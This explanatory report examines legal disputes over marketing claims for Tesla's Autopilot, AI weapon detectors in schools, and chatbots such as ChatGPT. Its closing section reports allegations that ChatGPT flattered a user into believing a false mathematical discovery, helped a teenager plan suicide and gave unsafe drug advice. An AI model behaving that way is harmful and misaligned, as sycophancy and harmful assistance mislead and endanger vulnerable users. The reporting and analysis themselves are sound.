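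The DMV alleged that overconfidence in the systems contributed to dozens of crashes and several deaths. The judge did not have to decide whether that was true. *Tesla engaged in deceptive marketing for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, judge rules* reports that, according to her ruling, the DMV may act against misleading advertising without evidence that the ads have deceived or harmed anyone. She also rejected financial restitution because the case had not established a measurable loss.

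Tesla complained that "not one single customer" had come forward to report a problem. That is a good reason not to treat the ruling as proof of harm, but it is poor evidence that nobody was misled, because a driver who wrongly thinks he can look away has no reason to complain until the car misses a hazard.

The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and said it would suspend the sales licence unless Tesla dealt with the name Autopilot within 60 days. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and in January 2026 it stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. On 17 February the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using the name in its California marketing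 and would keep its licences. It will be hard to tell from later crash figures whether the new wording made drivers more careful, because Tesla changed what it sold at about the same time.

Tesla complied with the ruling but asked a Los Angeles court to vacate the DMV's order in a complaint dated 13 February. Tesla said the order "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser, as Konnath (2026) reports in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*. It argued that the DMV had never proved that consumers were confused about whether the cars could safely drive without a human.

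Federal judges have read some of Tesla's publicity more favourably. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled against investors who had sued over Tesla's marketing of its driving technology. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025) quotes the judges' reasoning that Tesla had said the technology needed a "fully attentive driver". They concluded that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had claimed only that a driver was safer with the technology than without it. The two rulings do not necessarily conflict, since a statement that is clear to investors may still mislead someone choosing a car.

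### Whether buyers saw the claim

The main problem for a group of Tesla buyers who sued over Full Self-Driving in California was that an advertisement can't directly mislead someone who never saw it.

Thomas LoSavio paid Tesla $8,000 for two driver-assistance packages in early 2017. He alleges that he relied on the claim that all new Teslas had the hardware needed for full self-driving, and on Musk's prediction that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. LoSavio asked to sue on behalf of other buyers in a class action, which a court allows only if the questions the buyers share outweigh those that differ between them.

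In August 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed this for the hardware claim in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025). Her reasoning depended on how Tesla sells cars. Tesla had no independent dealers and bought no television or magazine advertisements. Its website was the main source of details about Full Self-Driving, and the Autopilot page carried the hardware claim from October 2016 until August 2024. Buyers could order the package without opening that page, but Lin thought it reasonable to infer that almost anyone spending thousands of dollars would have read it. She did not infer the same about the cross-country drive. Musk had repeated that prediction on Twitter, but one of those posts drew only about 300 engagements.

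Tesla appealed, arguing that the plaintiff had too little evidence that buyers had seen the claim. On 16 October 2026, a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel agreed and threw out the class certification. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla’s Self-Driving Claims* (2026), the judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before paying. The buyers' lawyers responded that the panel had not fully appreciated how important the hardware claim was to Tesla's marketing.

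This matters because a California court can infer that a group of buyers relied on a false statement, without questioning each of them, if the statement was important and the seller made it to all of them. The court can't infer this if some of them never saw the statement. Each buyer may then have to prove what he read and that it influenced him, which few people will do over several thousand dollars.

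The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether the hardware claim was false or whether anyone had relied on it, and the lawsuit continues. Tesla denies the allegations, and it had suggested in its promotional material that full self-driving would have to wait for testing and regulatory approval. But Musk said on a 2024 earnings call that the company would have to upgrade the computers of customers who had bought Full Self-Driving with older hardware.

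The buyers were suing over money, but the same question arises after a crash. If a driver never visited the Autopilot page, its wording can't have influenced him directly. But anyone who switches on Autopilot has probably seen or heard the name. Lin drew a similar distinction in the order, noting that every purchaser sees a product's label. A court would still have to ask whether the name changed how the driver behaved.

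### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee dropped his phone while driving his Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. While he bent down to look for it, the car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as they stood beside the SUV. Angulo and the Benavides family settled with McGee and also sued Tesla.

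McGee admitted that he had been distracted. "I trusted the technology too much," he testified, according to *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (Condon, 2025). He had believed that the car would warn him and brake if it detected something in front of it. This is unusually direct evidence of overreliance, though he gave it after the crash and had an obvious reason to share the blame. In the testimony Condon quotes, McGee doesn't say where his belief came from. It could have come from Tesla's advertising, or from months of driving a car that had braked for him before.

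The plaintiffs mainly criticized the car's design. They said Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads like this one, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. Their lawyers used the marketing to support this argument, telling the jury that the name Autopilot showed Tesla's willingness to mislead people, since other carmakers used terms such as "driver assist". The judge's pretrial opinion also discussed a 2016 Tesla video, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Tesla told viewers in the video that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", but the footage later turned out to have been staged.

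Advertising can matter in a design-defect case because one of Florida's tests is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. If a company advertises that its car nearly drives itself, consumers may reasonably expect more of it. Florida's other test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, and a plaintiff can meet it without mentioning advertising.

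In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The victims' losses came to about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

The jury therefore rejected Tesla's position that McGee alone was to blame. But Tesla's 33% share of fault covers the whole crash and doesn't separate marketing from design. If Tesla had blocked Autopilot on that road, McGee would have had to drive the car himself, whatever he had read about Autopilot. The punitive award is just as hard to divide. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that the jury heard about Tesla's exaggerations, but also about earlier crashes and suggestions that the company had deleted data from this crash.

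At trial, Tesla's lawyer stressed that the company tells drivers to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and that McGee was speeding. After the verdict, Tesla told the court that McGee deserved all the blame, that the car was not defective and that the verdict defied common sense. It also argued that the plaintiffs had misled the jury by bringing up Musk and by suggesting that Tesla had hidden evidence, which it described as a mistake. It said that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", that it had not shown the reckless disregard for life that punitive damages require, and that the verdict would discourage companies from adding safety features.

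In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supported" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Stempel, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit.

Several business groups defend Tesla in more detail in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They point out that McGee was steering with one hand and pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's assistance features. They say that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, that the three missing features were not standard, and that braking for objects beside the road could make cars stop suddenly and needlessly. They also argue that Tesla had no duty to warn drivers about the obvious danger of looking for a phone.

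The point about the accelerator is strong, because it means Autopilot was not fully controlling the car's speed. The argument about obvious danger is less convincing. Looking for a phone while driving an ordinary car is obviously dangerous, but the plaintiffs complained that Tesla had made it seem less dangerous in this one. It is also not clear that all three features were beyond the technology of the time. In 2019, IIHS described Cadillac's Super Cruise as using a camera to check whether the driver was looking ahead.

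Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, they want the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the victims' losses. The limit would cut the total to about $170 million. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation asks the court to throw out the punitive damages entirely, partly because the jury put most of the blame on the driver. These groups filed their briefs in July 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

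Benavides was unusual because the person who died was a bystander, whereas in most fatal Autopilot crashes the driver dies. In many states, a driver who was 67% at fault could recover nothing from Tesla, even if a jury found that the company's advertising contributed to the crash.

Another lawsuit challenged the Autopilot name more directly. In February 2023, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez was using Autopilot on a California motorway when his Model S hit a parked fire engine at about 70 miles an hour. He died, and his brother Caleb was seriously injured. The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective and that the name and Musk's public statements, including his remark that Autopilot was perhaps better than a human driver, had misled customers. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) that Judge Vince Chhabria let the claim of fraudulent misrepresentation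 go ahead in May 2025 and described the name as misleading. A jury would have had to consider whether Mendoza relied on what Tesla had said. Tesla settled on confidential terms before the trial, so no jury will decide whether the name contributed to his death.

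## AI weapon detection in schools

Students have no say in which weapon detector their school buys, and most never see its advertising, so a false claim can harm them only through the adults who buy the system, set it up and respond to its alarms. Evolv and Omnilert sell quite different products to American schools, but either one can miss a weapon or flag a harmless object. Staff can also mishandle an alarm, and the seller may have promised more than the product can do. More honest advertising would help with only some of these failures.

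Evolv Express is a scanner that students walk through at the school entrance. According to Ferguson's statement on the case, it uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of the objects they carry. It can find a gun in a backpack, but only because the gun contains metal. In a complaint quoted by EFF, a digital rights group, the FTC said that calling Express a weapon detector instead of a metal detector was "solely a marketing distinction".

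Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, describes Omnilert's Gun Detect as software that searches footage from a school's existing cameras for objects resembling firearms. If the software rates a threat as likely enough, Omnilert's staff review the images and pass them to school security, who decide whether to involve the police. Gun Detect can find a gun only after somebody has taken it out, whereas Express checks for concealed metal at the door.

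### What Evolv promised

According to the FTC, Evolv advertised that its Express scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, raise fewer false alarms than metal detectors and cut labor costs by 70%. More than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners when the FTC filed its complaint in November 2024.

These promises are hard to keep all at once. Knives and ring binders both contain metal, so a scanner sensitive enough to catch more knives will also stop more students with binders. In October 2022, a student at a high school in Utica, New York, stabbed a classmate, Ehni Ler Htoo, with a seven-inch knife that had reportedly passed through an Express scanner. Officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate doubled to 50%, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*.

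Over seven months, scanners in Dorchester County, Maryland, raised 33,515 alerts in 145,460 scans, and staff confirmed 123 weapons. About 23% of the scans that turned up no weapon set off an alarm, close to the rate in Utica before officials raised the sensitivity. Guards had to check roughly 270 false alarms for every weapon they found, partly because so few students carry one. Cera and Koppelman obtained the figures through a public records request and reported them in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*. Their publisher has a financial stake, because its affiliate Hunterbrook Capital owned Evolv shares at the time, but the figures are unflattering to Evolv, which is some reason to believe them. They don't include any weapons that got through undetected.

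In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to catch more knives. It told customers that the scanner would still miss some, that false alarms would increase and that they might need extra staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts and other ways to divert harmless items by hand, which, the FTC argued, made Express more like a traditional, cheaper metal detector. Extra staff would be expensive. KSL reports that Granite School District in Utah pays $280,000 for a four-year lease and $250,000 a year for people to run the scanners, so over four years the staff cost more than three times as much as the equipment. A district that believed the 70% figure could badly misjudge its budget.

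The FTC also accused Evolv of misleading buyers about a test. Evolv had promoted a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as the work of a "fully independent third party". According to the complaint, Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the center to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at its conferences. If that is true, the misrepresentation may have done more harm than the slogans, because districts that can't run their own tests have to rely on tests done by others.

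Evolv responded that the FTC "did not challenge the core efficacy" of its products, only how the company had described them in past marketing, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*. The settlement did let Evolv keep selling the same scanner, but the allegation that Express was unreliable at average settings is a criticism of the product as well as of its description.

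Htoo sued Evolv in 2023, arguing that it had misrepresented its technology and was responsible for his stabbing (Louisville Public Media, 2023). Whether the advertising contributed to the stabbing depends on why the school used a less sensitive setting. If Evolv had led staff to believe that this setting caught large knives, an honest description might have persuaded them to raise the sensitivity beforehand. If staff chose the setting to keep the line moving, they might have chosen it even with an honest description.

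### Sixty of 65 customers stayed

The settlement bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about detection, false alarms, screening speed, labor costs and test results. It did not include a fine, but it required Evolv to let some schools out of their multi-year contracts. According to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), schools qualified if they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023, unless they had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, had bought 15 or more scanners, or had added scanners more than 45 days after they started using the first ones. Presumably the FTC thought the excluded buyers were better able to judge the product for themselves.

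Evolv (2025) reported that 60 of 65 eligible customers kept their contracts. Four of the 65 acquired more scanners. The five that cancelled all asked to keep their scanners until the end of the school year.

Perhaps most of these schools were satisfied. By the time Evolv sent the notices, they had held their contracts for at least 17 months and had probably learned a lot about the scanners. Wyoming Valley West School District, one of the 65, had compared several options before buying and has since expanded its fleet by half. Cera and Koppelman also spoke to security directors who trusted the scanners, though some of their districts may not have qualified to cancel. Lawrence Fernandez, security director for a district in Madera, said that Evolv had been open with him about the limits of some settings. He still had law enforcement professionals walk through the scanners with "every weapon imaginable".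 The security director in Niagara Falls liked that Express shows where on the body an object is, whereas metal detectors "just beep". Buyers like these would have learned little from the FTC's allegations.

But the order excluded schools that had run a long pilot, so the 65 did not include some of the buyers who had tested the scanners most thoroughly before signing. Daily use is also a poor substitute for a test, because staff notice false alarms but don't learn of a missed knife unless someone later finds or uses it. A school could therefore be happy with a scanner that misses half of all knives. To find out how many it misses, staff would have to carry knives through it on purpose, as Fernandez's testers did.

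A scanner that misses knives can still discourage students from bringing them. Prince William County recorded 72% fewer non-firearm weapons, including knives, in its first school year with Evolv than in the year before. This comparison can't rule out other causes, but deterrence is plausible. Deterrence depends on what students believe the scanner can do, so Evolv's exaggerations may have strengthened it, at least until someone got a knife through.

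The other explanation is that schools don't like to undo a purchase. Those that wanted to keep their contract were told in the notice, "you don't have to do anything". To cancel, a district had to act within 60 days in the middle of a school year. It would then have had to find a replacement and explain to parents why it had bought the scanners, and it would have got back none of the money it had already paid. One email from the Dorchester records reads, "Doing nothing was NOT an option." Jefferson County in Kentucky agreed to pay $11.7 million over two years for Evolv scanners while the FTC was already investigating the company. After the settlement, its head of communications said nothing had changed.

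According to NBC 5 Chicago, Utica cancelled its contract after the stabbing. But Columbus, Ohio, kept its scanners even though there was a stabbing at one of its high schools two months after it signed a $3 million contract. A spokesperson said fewer people were trying to bring guns into its high schools.

The count of 60 fits both explanations. Renewals would be better evidence because a district must decide again and spend new money. Cera and Koppelman report that the vast majority of Evolv's customers renew. The five that cancelled evidently preferred a scanner they no longer wanted to having none for the rest of the year, as one would expect if schools feel they must have something at the door.

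The notice gave buyers very little of the truth, so their response does not show that the truth makes no difference to them. Evolv had to write that the FTC considered some of its claims misleading and link to more information about the case, but the notice did not identify the misleading claims or give the number of knives the scanner missed. Schools might also have kept the scanners but raised the sensitivity or hired more guards, and Evolv's count would not include those changes.

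Holyoak supported the complaint but objected that the FTC had no power to let schools cancel their contracts. The agency had sued under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the FTC can't use this section to recover money for consumers. Holyoak argued that the notice rewrote contracts that contained no right to cancel, and in effect gave schools a refund by releasing them from future payments. By the same logic, she warned, the FTC could undo a customer's purchase of an extended warranty because a car dealer had lied about it.

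Ferguson agreed that the cancellation right was "on the very edge" of the agency's authority but thought it lawful. He argued that the order only stops Evolv from collecting future fees under contracts it allegedly won by deception, and does not refund what schools have already paid. Evolv had agreed to the terms, so no court had to decide between his view and Holyoak's. If Holyoak is right, an FTC case under this section can protect a seller's future customers, but customers the seller has already misled must keep paying or sue the seller themselves.

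### The gun at Antioch High School

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. He killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante, wounded others and then killed himself. The district had agreed in 2023 to spend $1 million on Omnilert's system, which raised no alarm before the shooting.

Musa reports that district officials said the gunman had been too far from the cameras, while Omnilert's chief executive said the gun had not been visible. These are different problems. If a camera recorded the gun but it appeared too small for the software to recognize, the product had a limit that buyers needed to know about. If no camera had a view of the gun, better software would not have helped.

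In a statement published with WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, Omnilert said the district had chosen to run the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras. Only one was in the cafeteria, and it was pointing at a different part of the room. That camera later raised an alert when police officers drew their guns, which is good evidence that the software was running, but not that it would have recognized a handgun at the gunman's distance.

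By this account, the software worked as designed, but the district had left a gap in its coverage. Omnilert believes the gunman kept his weapon hidden until he started shooting, in which case even perfect coverage would have given almost no warning. The district has since put the software on more cameras and bought Evolv scanners for all its middle and high schools. A scanner at the door is a sensible response to a hidden gun, although Evolv had recently settled with the FTC over its claims.

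In May 2026, Antonyous Henin, whom the gunman shot in the arm, sued Omnilert and the company that installed its system. According to Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026), he accuses Omnilert of defective design, failure to warn buyers of known limits, negligent misrepresentation and violations of Tennessee's consumer protection law. His complaint cites old versions of Omnilert's website, which advertised "unparalleled reliability" and detection "before a shot is fired". It also cites a claim, quoted in Landymore's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*, that AI gun detection "could have mitigated or prevented tragedy" at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Florida, where a gunman killed 17 people in 2018.

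Omnilert might defend "unparalleled reliability" as puffery. The claim that its system detects a gun before a shot is fired is a factual one, but it can be true only if the attacker shows the gun early enough and in view of one of the system's cameras. Buyers need to know this condition, and most people would not infer it from the slogan.

After the shooting, Omnilert reportedly removed its references to reliability and added a disclosure about false alerts. Henin's lawyers call these changes an implicit admission that the earlier marketing was misleading. A jury may never hear about them, because courts generally don't accept later safety improvements as proof of liability. If they did, companies would have a reason to leave dangers unfixed during a lawsuit. The same reasoning seems to apply to advertising, since a company is less likely to correct a false claim if the correction will count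 against it in court.

Henin will probably find it harder to connect the marketing to his injury. Much depends on what Omnilert told the district before the district decided which cameras to use. If the company warned that a single camera could not cover the cafeteria, the district took a known risk. If the company let officials believe that a quarter of the cameras was enough to detect a gunman before he fired, its promises helped create the gap in coverage. Henin also alleges that the installer positioned the cameras negligently, which could have left the same gap even if the advertising was honest.

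### An alert that staff had already cancelled

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, while they waited for a ride home from football practice. Omnilert's software flagged him as possibly holding a gun. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two district safety officials and a member of the police department had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23. Police drew their guns and handcuffed Allen.

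The first error came from the software, but accounts of its cause differ. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the Doritos bag. According to The Baltimore Banner, the state's inspector general for education concluded that the position and angle of Allen's hand, not the bag, had triggered the alert. According to the students' complaint, as summarized in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*, Omnilert's own reviewers then missed the error and passed the alert on.

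The district's reviewers corrected the mistake two minutes later, and the police came only because the principal did not see the correction in time. The inspector general found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. Zooming in on a phone could easily cause someone to overlook the text saying that staff had cancelled the alert, and the principal noticed it only after the police had cleared the school grounds. The district said it had trained principals in person before switching the system on, but it could not give investigators any attendance records. The investigators recommended training twice a year, having staff view alerts in Omnilert's app instead of by text, and reviewing how many people receive them.

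Omnilert said that its system had "functioned as intended". In *Handcuffed for Eating Doritos*, Branch (2025), a former teacher, found this absurd because police had pointed guns at a child with a snack. Omnilert has a point if it means that the software's job is to flag possible guns for people to check. But then the checking is an essential part of the product, and a school that buys the software without a reliable way to cancel an alert has an incomplete safety system.

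Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials in November 2026. They allege that police made all four kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. They accuse Omnilert of negligence and school officials of failing to set up adequate procedures, and they want a court to bar the district from using such software until it has proper rules for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Unlike Henin's case, theirs doesn't depend on what Omnilert advertised. The principal didn't notice a text message, and more modest advertising would not have changed that.

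The system had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% had required a call to the police. Showing that figure at the top of each alert might have helped, because it would give a principal good reason to phone the security office first. But staff who know that nearly every alert is false may also be slow to act on a real one, so the district would have to tell them exactly whom to call and how quickly.

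## Claims that chatbots can reason, diagnose and be used safely

A school can test a weapon scanner by carrying knives through it because the scanner has only one use, while a chatbot like ChatGPT has thousands. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, describes advertisements that show the chatbot helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, price tamales and fix cars. A product with no single intended use can't have a single accuracy figure, and its maker can't easily call any use improper.

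A chatbot can also be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks similar. Someone who has cooked many good dinners from its recipes has reason to trust its recipes, but has learned nothing about its advice on mixing medicines. Experience weakened the effect of a claim in Yin and colleagues' experiments, but experience with a chatbot may make users more likely to believe claims about tasks they have never checked.

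Strong claims about these models can be true, because the models' abilities are real and growing fast. A claim that was wrong about one model may be true of its successor, as happened with Microsoft's 2018 claim about translation. A seller needs evidence about the current model on the task it is being sold for, and a critic who calls the claim false should have the same kind of evidence.

### What "reasoning" means

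In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that language models solved more problems if they first wrote out intermediate steps, which the researchers called a chain of thought. Their largest model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 18% to 57%. Companies now train models to write such steps before answering, and sell them as "reasoning" models or offer a "thinking" mode.

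In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue that these words carry two meanings. In the narrow technical sense, a model "reasons" when it produces text before its final answer, whereas in everyday use reasoning means working something out with understanding. They coin the term "glosslighting" for using a technically redefined word to evoke its everyday meaning while keeping the technical one to fall back on. They point out that Wei and colleagues explicitly left open whether the network was really reasoning, but called their paper "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models".

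They find the same pattern in the term "alignment", which suggests harmony with human values although engineers usually measure it by narrow proxies, such as how well a model's answers match people's stated preferences. LexisNexis similarly narrowed its claim when it explained that "hallucination-free" referred only to its linked citations.

LaCroix and colleagues object to the foreseeable effect of an ambiguous word such as "reasoning" and to the rewards for using it. They don't accuse every speaker of intending to deceive. But they did not measure what buyers take the word to mean, so they don't show that it conveys anything false. They also call the models' gains on standard tests "alleged", which is too dismissive. If a buyer takes "reasoning" to mean that the model gets more multi-step problems right, the claim is true.

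Other inferences from the word "reasoning" are less safe. People expect someone who reasons well to notice that a vital fact is missing, and to get an easy problem right if she can do a hard one. A chatbot may do neither, and a high score on hard problems doesn't show that it will. People may also expect to catch mistakes by reading the steps, but in an experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the steps accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw only the answers. To test whether the wording itself makes people careless, researchers could give two groups the same chatbot, call its slower setting "Thinking" for one and "Longer answer" for the other, and count how often each group checks a fact.

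### Experts in your pocket

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promoted it as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", a slogan that mentions no test and that Florida now cites against the company. OpenAI had made a more careful comparison in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), which reported that its o1 model outscored experts with doctorates on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The company added that this meant only that o1 was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve, not that it was more capable than a PhD in every respect.

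That version states the task, the comparison and the limit, all of which the slogan omits. Sayyed regards "Like an expert in your pocket" as puffery, and OpenAI could say the same of Altman's line. But "Ph.D. level" is more specific than "expert". Someone could reasonably take it to mean that the model answers specialist questions about as reliably as a specialist. Researchers can test that claim, and for some kinds of question it is true or even understates the model's reliability.

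Multiple-choice questions leave out a lot of what people pay experts for. They don't require a model to identify questions it can't answer, which the models in Demir's legal test often failed to do when the right answer wasn't on the list. A chemist with a doctorate will also usually send you to someone else for tax advice, but a chatbot answers chemistry and tax questions in the same confident tone, so its users can't tell from the tone when a question is outside its competence.

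Florida's evidence against the claim has gaps too. The state cites a study led by European broadcasters in which AI assistants misrepresented the news about 45% of the time, lawyers who filed court papers citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and a tax answer that included the assurance "You do NOT need a CPA." The news study covered several companies' assistants, so its 45% figure does not measure ChatGPT alone. A model can also misreport the news and still solve physics problems better than most physicists. Although these errors are good evidence against a claim of general reliability, they do little to disprove a claim of expertise in science.

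The complaint also quotes a July 2025 blog post in which OpenAI wrote that on "realistic data science tasks" its ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance by a significant margin". Florida uses the quotation to show that OpenAI promotes ChatGPT for nearly everything. But this claim is narrower than Altman's slogan and much easier to check, and none of the errors Florida lists in news, law or tax is relevant to it.

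### A diagnosis and a worried patient

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, its AI system for medical diagnosis. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before they settled on an answer. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives the results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
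|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

On the very hard cases, the physicians could use reference materials. The results are strong evidence that AI can beat generalist physicians at diagnosis when it has to ask for the information it needs. This is also a more realistic test than a licensing exam, which provides the relevant facts and a list of possible answers. The emergency cases matter more for most patients because they show that the system's lead extends beyond unusual cases.

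The title goes beyond what the study tested. Microsoft can reply that it wrote "building", so superintelligence is a goal rather than a description. Tesla's lawyers similarly said that "Full Self-Driving Capability" referred to future software. A reader who sees the title above a score of 83% may still conclude that the machine is better than doctors at medicine as a whole.

Unlike real patients, a simulated patient doesn't forget when the pain started or hide how much he drinks. The system also didn't have to examine anyone, choose a treatment or notice that the treatment wasn't working, and the study could not show whether patients would live longer if their doctors used it. The study compared the system with generalists, who would normally send a baffling case to a specialist. The *Journal* also chooses cases because they are unusual. Thousands of people with ordinary headaches would use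 a phone app for each one with a brain hemorrhage, and a score on medical puzzles doesn't measure how many people the app would needlessly send to hospital.

The study also did not test chatbots' use by ordinary people seeking advice at home. Andrew Bean and colleagues tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomized trial with 1,298 participants. Participants read descriptions of medical situations, drawn from a set of ten, and had to work out what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. The others used any source they liked, such as a search engine.

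When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who didn't use them. Even without a human user, the models recommended the right level of care in only 56.3% of cases.

Most of the failures to identify the condition therefore came from the conversation. Users left out symptoms, or the model mentioned the right condition and they didn't pick it out from the other suggestions. If that loss stayed the same, even a model that was right every time on the full description would raise the users' result only to

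34.5% ÷ 0.949 ≈ 36%.

Florida cites this trial as showing that AI misdiagnoses laypeople as often as they misdiagnose themselves. That summary doesn't make clear whether the AI or the user made the mistake, and the comparison group could look things up. Knowing who made the mistake doesn't help a patient who ends up with the wrong idea, but it is important for judging an advertisement, because a company could truthfully advertise about 95% accuracy for a product that helps its customers reach the right answer a third of the time.

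The trial also found that the models' advice could change with small differences in users' wording. Florida quotes an extreme example in which two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The three models date from 2024, and today's are better. MAI-DxO asks for the facts it needs, which might prevent some of the omissions that hurt participants' results in Bean's trial. Researchers could easily test this by repeating the trial with a current model and new volunteers. Until someone does, a company that wants to advertise a chatbot for home use has good evidence that such systems can diagnose, but much less evidence that its customers will benefit.

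Health advice also includes many tasks besides diagnosis. Florida's complaint describes the death of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager whose parents have sued OpenAI. It alleges that ChatGPT told him he could safely combine kratom, a supplement, with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax. Neither Microsoft's study nor Bean's trial measured how well a chatbot answers a question like that, but a user who has heard that AI outperforms doctors could easily assume that such answers had been tested.

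### What the states call deceptive

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June 2026. The first numbered paragraph of its complaint reads only "Not so", which is a reply to OpenAI's line "Built with safety in mind", according to News From The States. The state also quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and cites social media posts assuring parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers.

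Florida alleges, however, that the free version of ChatGPT doesn't check ages. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, but the state says they alert a parent only in limited situations, and only if the family has chosen to link the child's account. If that is right, a parent who reads about the controls but doesn't link the account may wrongly believe they are already working.

Florida also complains that the advertisements about farms and health care don't disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. OpenAI does warn in the product that "ChatGPT can make mistakes", so the court may face the same problem as with Apple's footnotes and Tesla's disclaimers.

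The harms described in the complaint include several suicides, a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people, and users who lost touch with reality. Florida alleges that ChatGPT helped 16-year-old Adam Raine plan his suicide and write a note. In another case, it persuaded Allan Brooks, who had never finished high school, that he had made a world-changing discovery in mathematics. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined Brooks's chat logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with him in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

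If these accounts are accurate, the immediate danger came from how the product behaved with vulnerable people. ChatGPT could have given Raine the same replies even if OpenAI had published nothing about safety. The company's assurances could still have contributed to such deaths by making parents less watchful, because a parent who thinks OpenAI has made ChatGPT safe for teenagers has less reason to check a child's phone. Showing this would require evidence of what particular parents had read and what they would otherwise have done. A state doesn't usually need that evidence to stop a deceptive claim, but it would matter far more if the state wanted to hold OpenAI responsible for a death because of its advertising.

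Florida accuses OpenAI of deceptive and unfair practices and calls its distribution of ChatGPT a public nuisance. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* lists the court orders the state wants, including orders that OpenAI stop misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and stop collecting children's data without their parents' consent. OpenAI could obey the first by rewriting its website without changing the chatbot, but to obey the second it would have to find out which users are children. Florida asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026).

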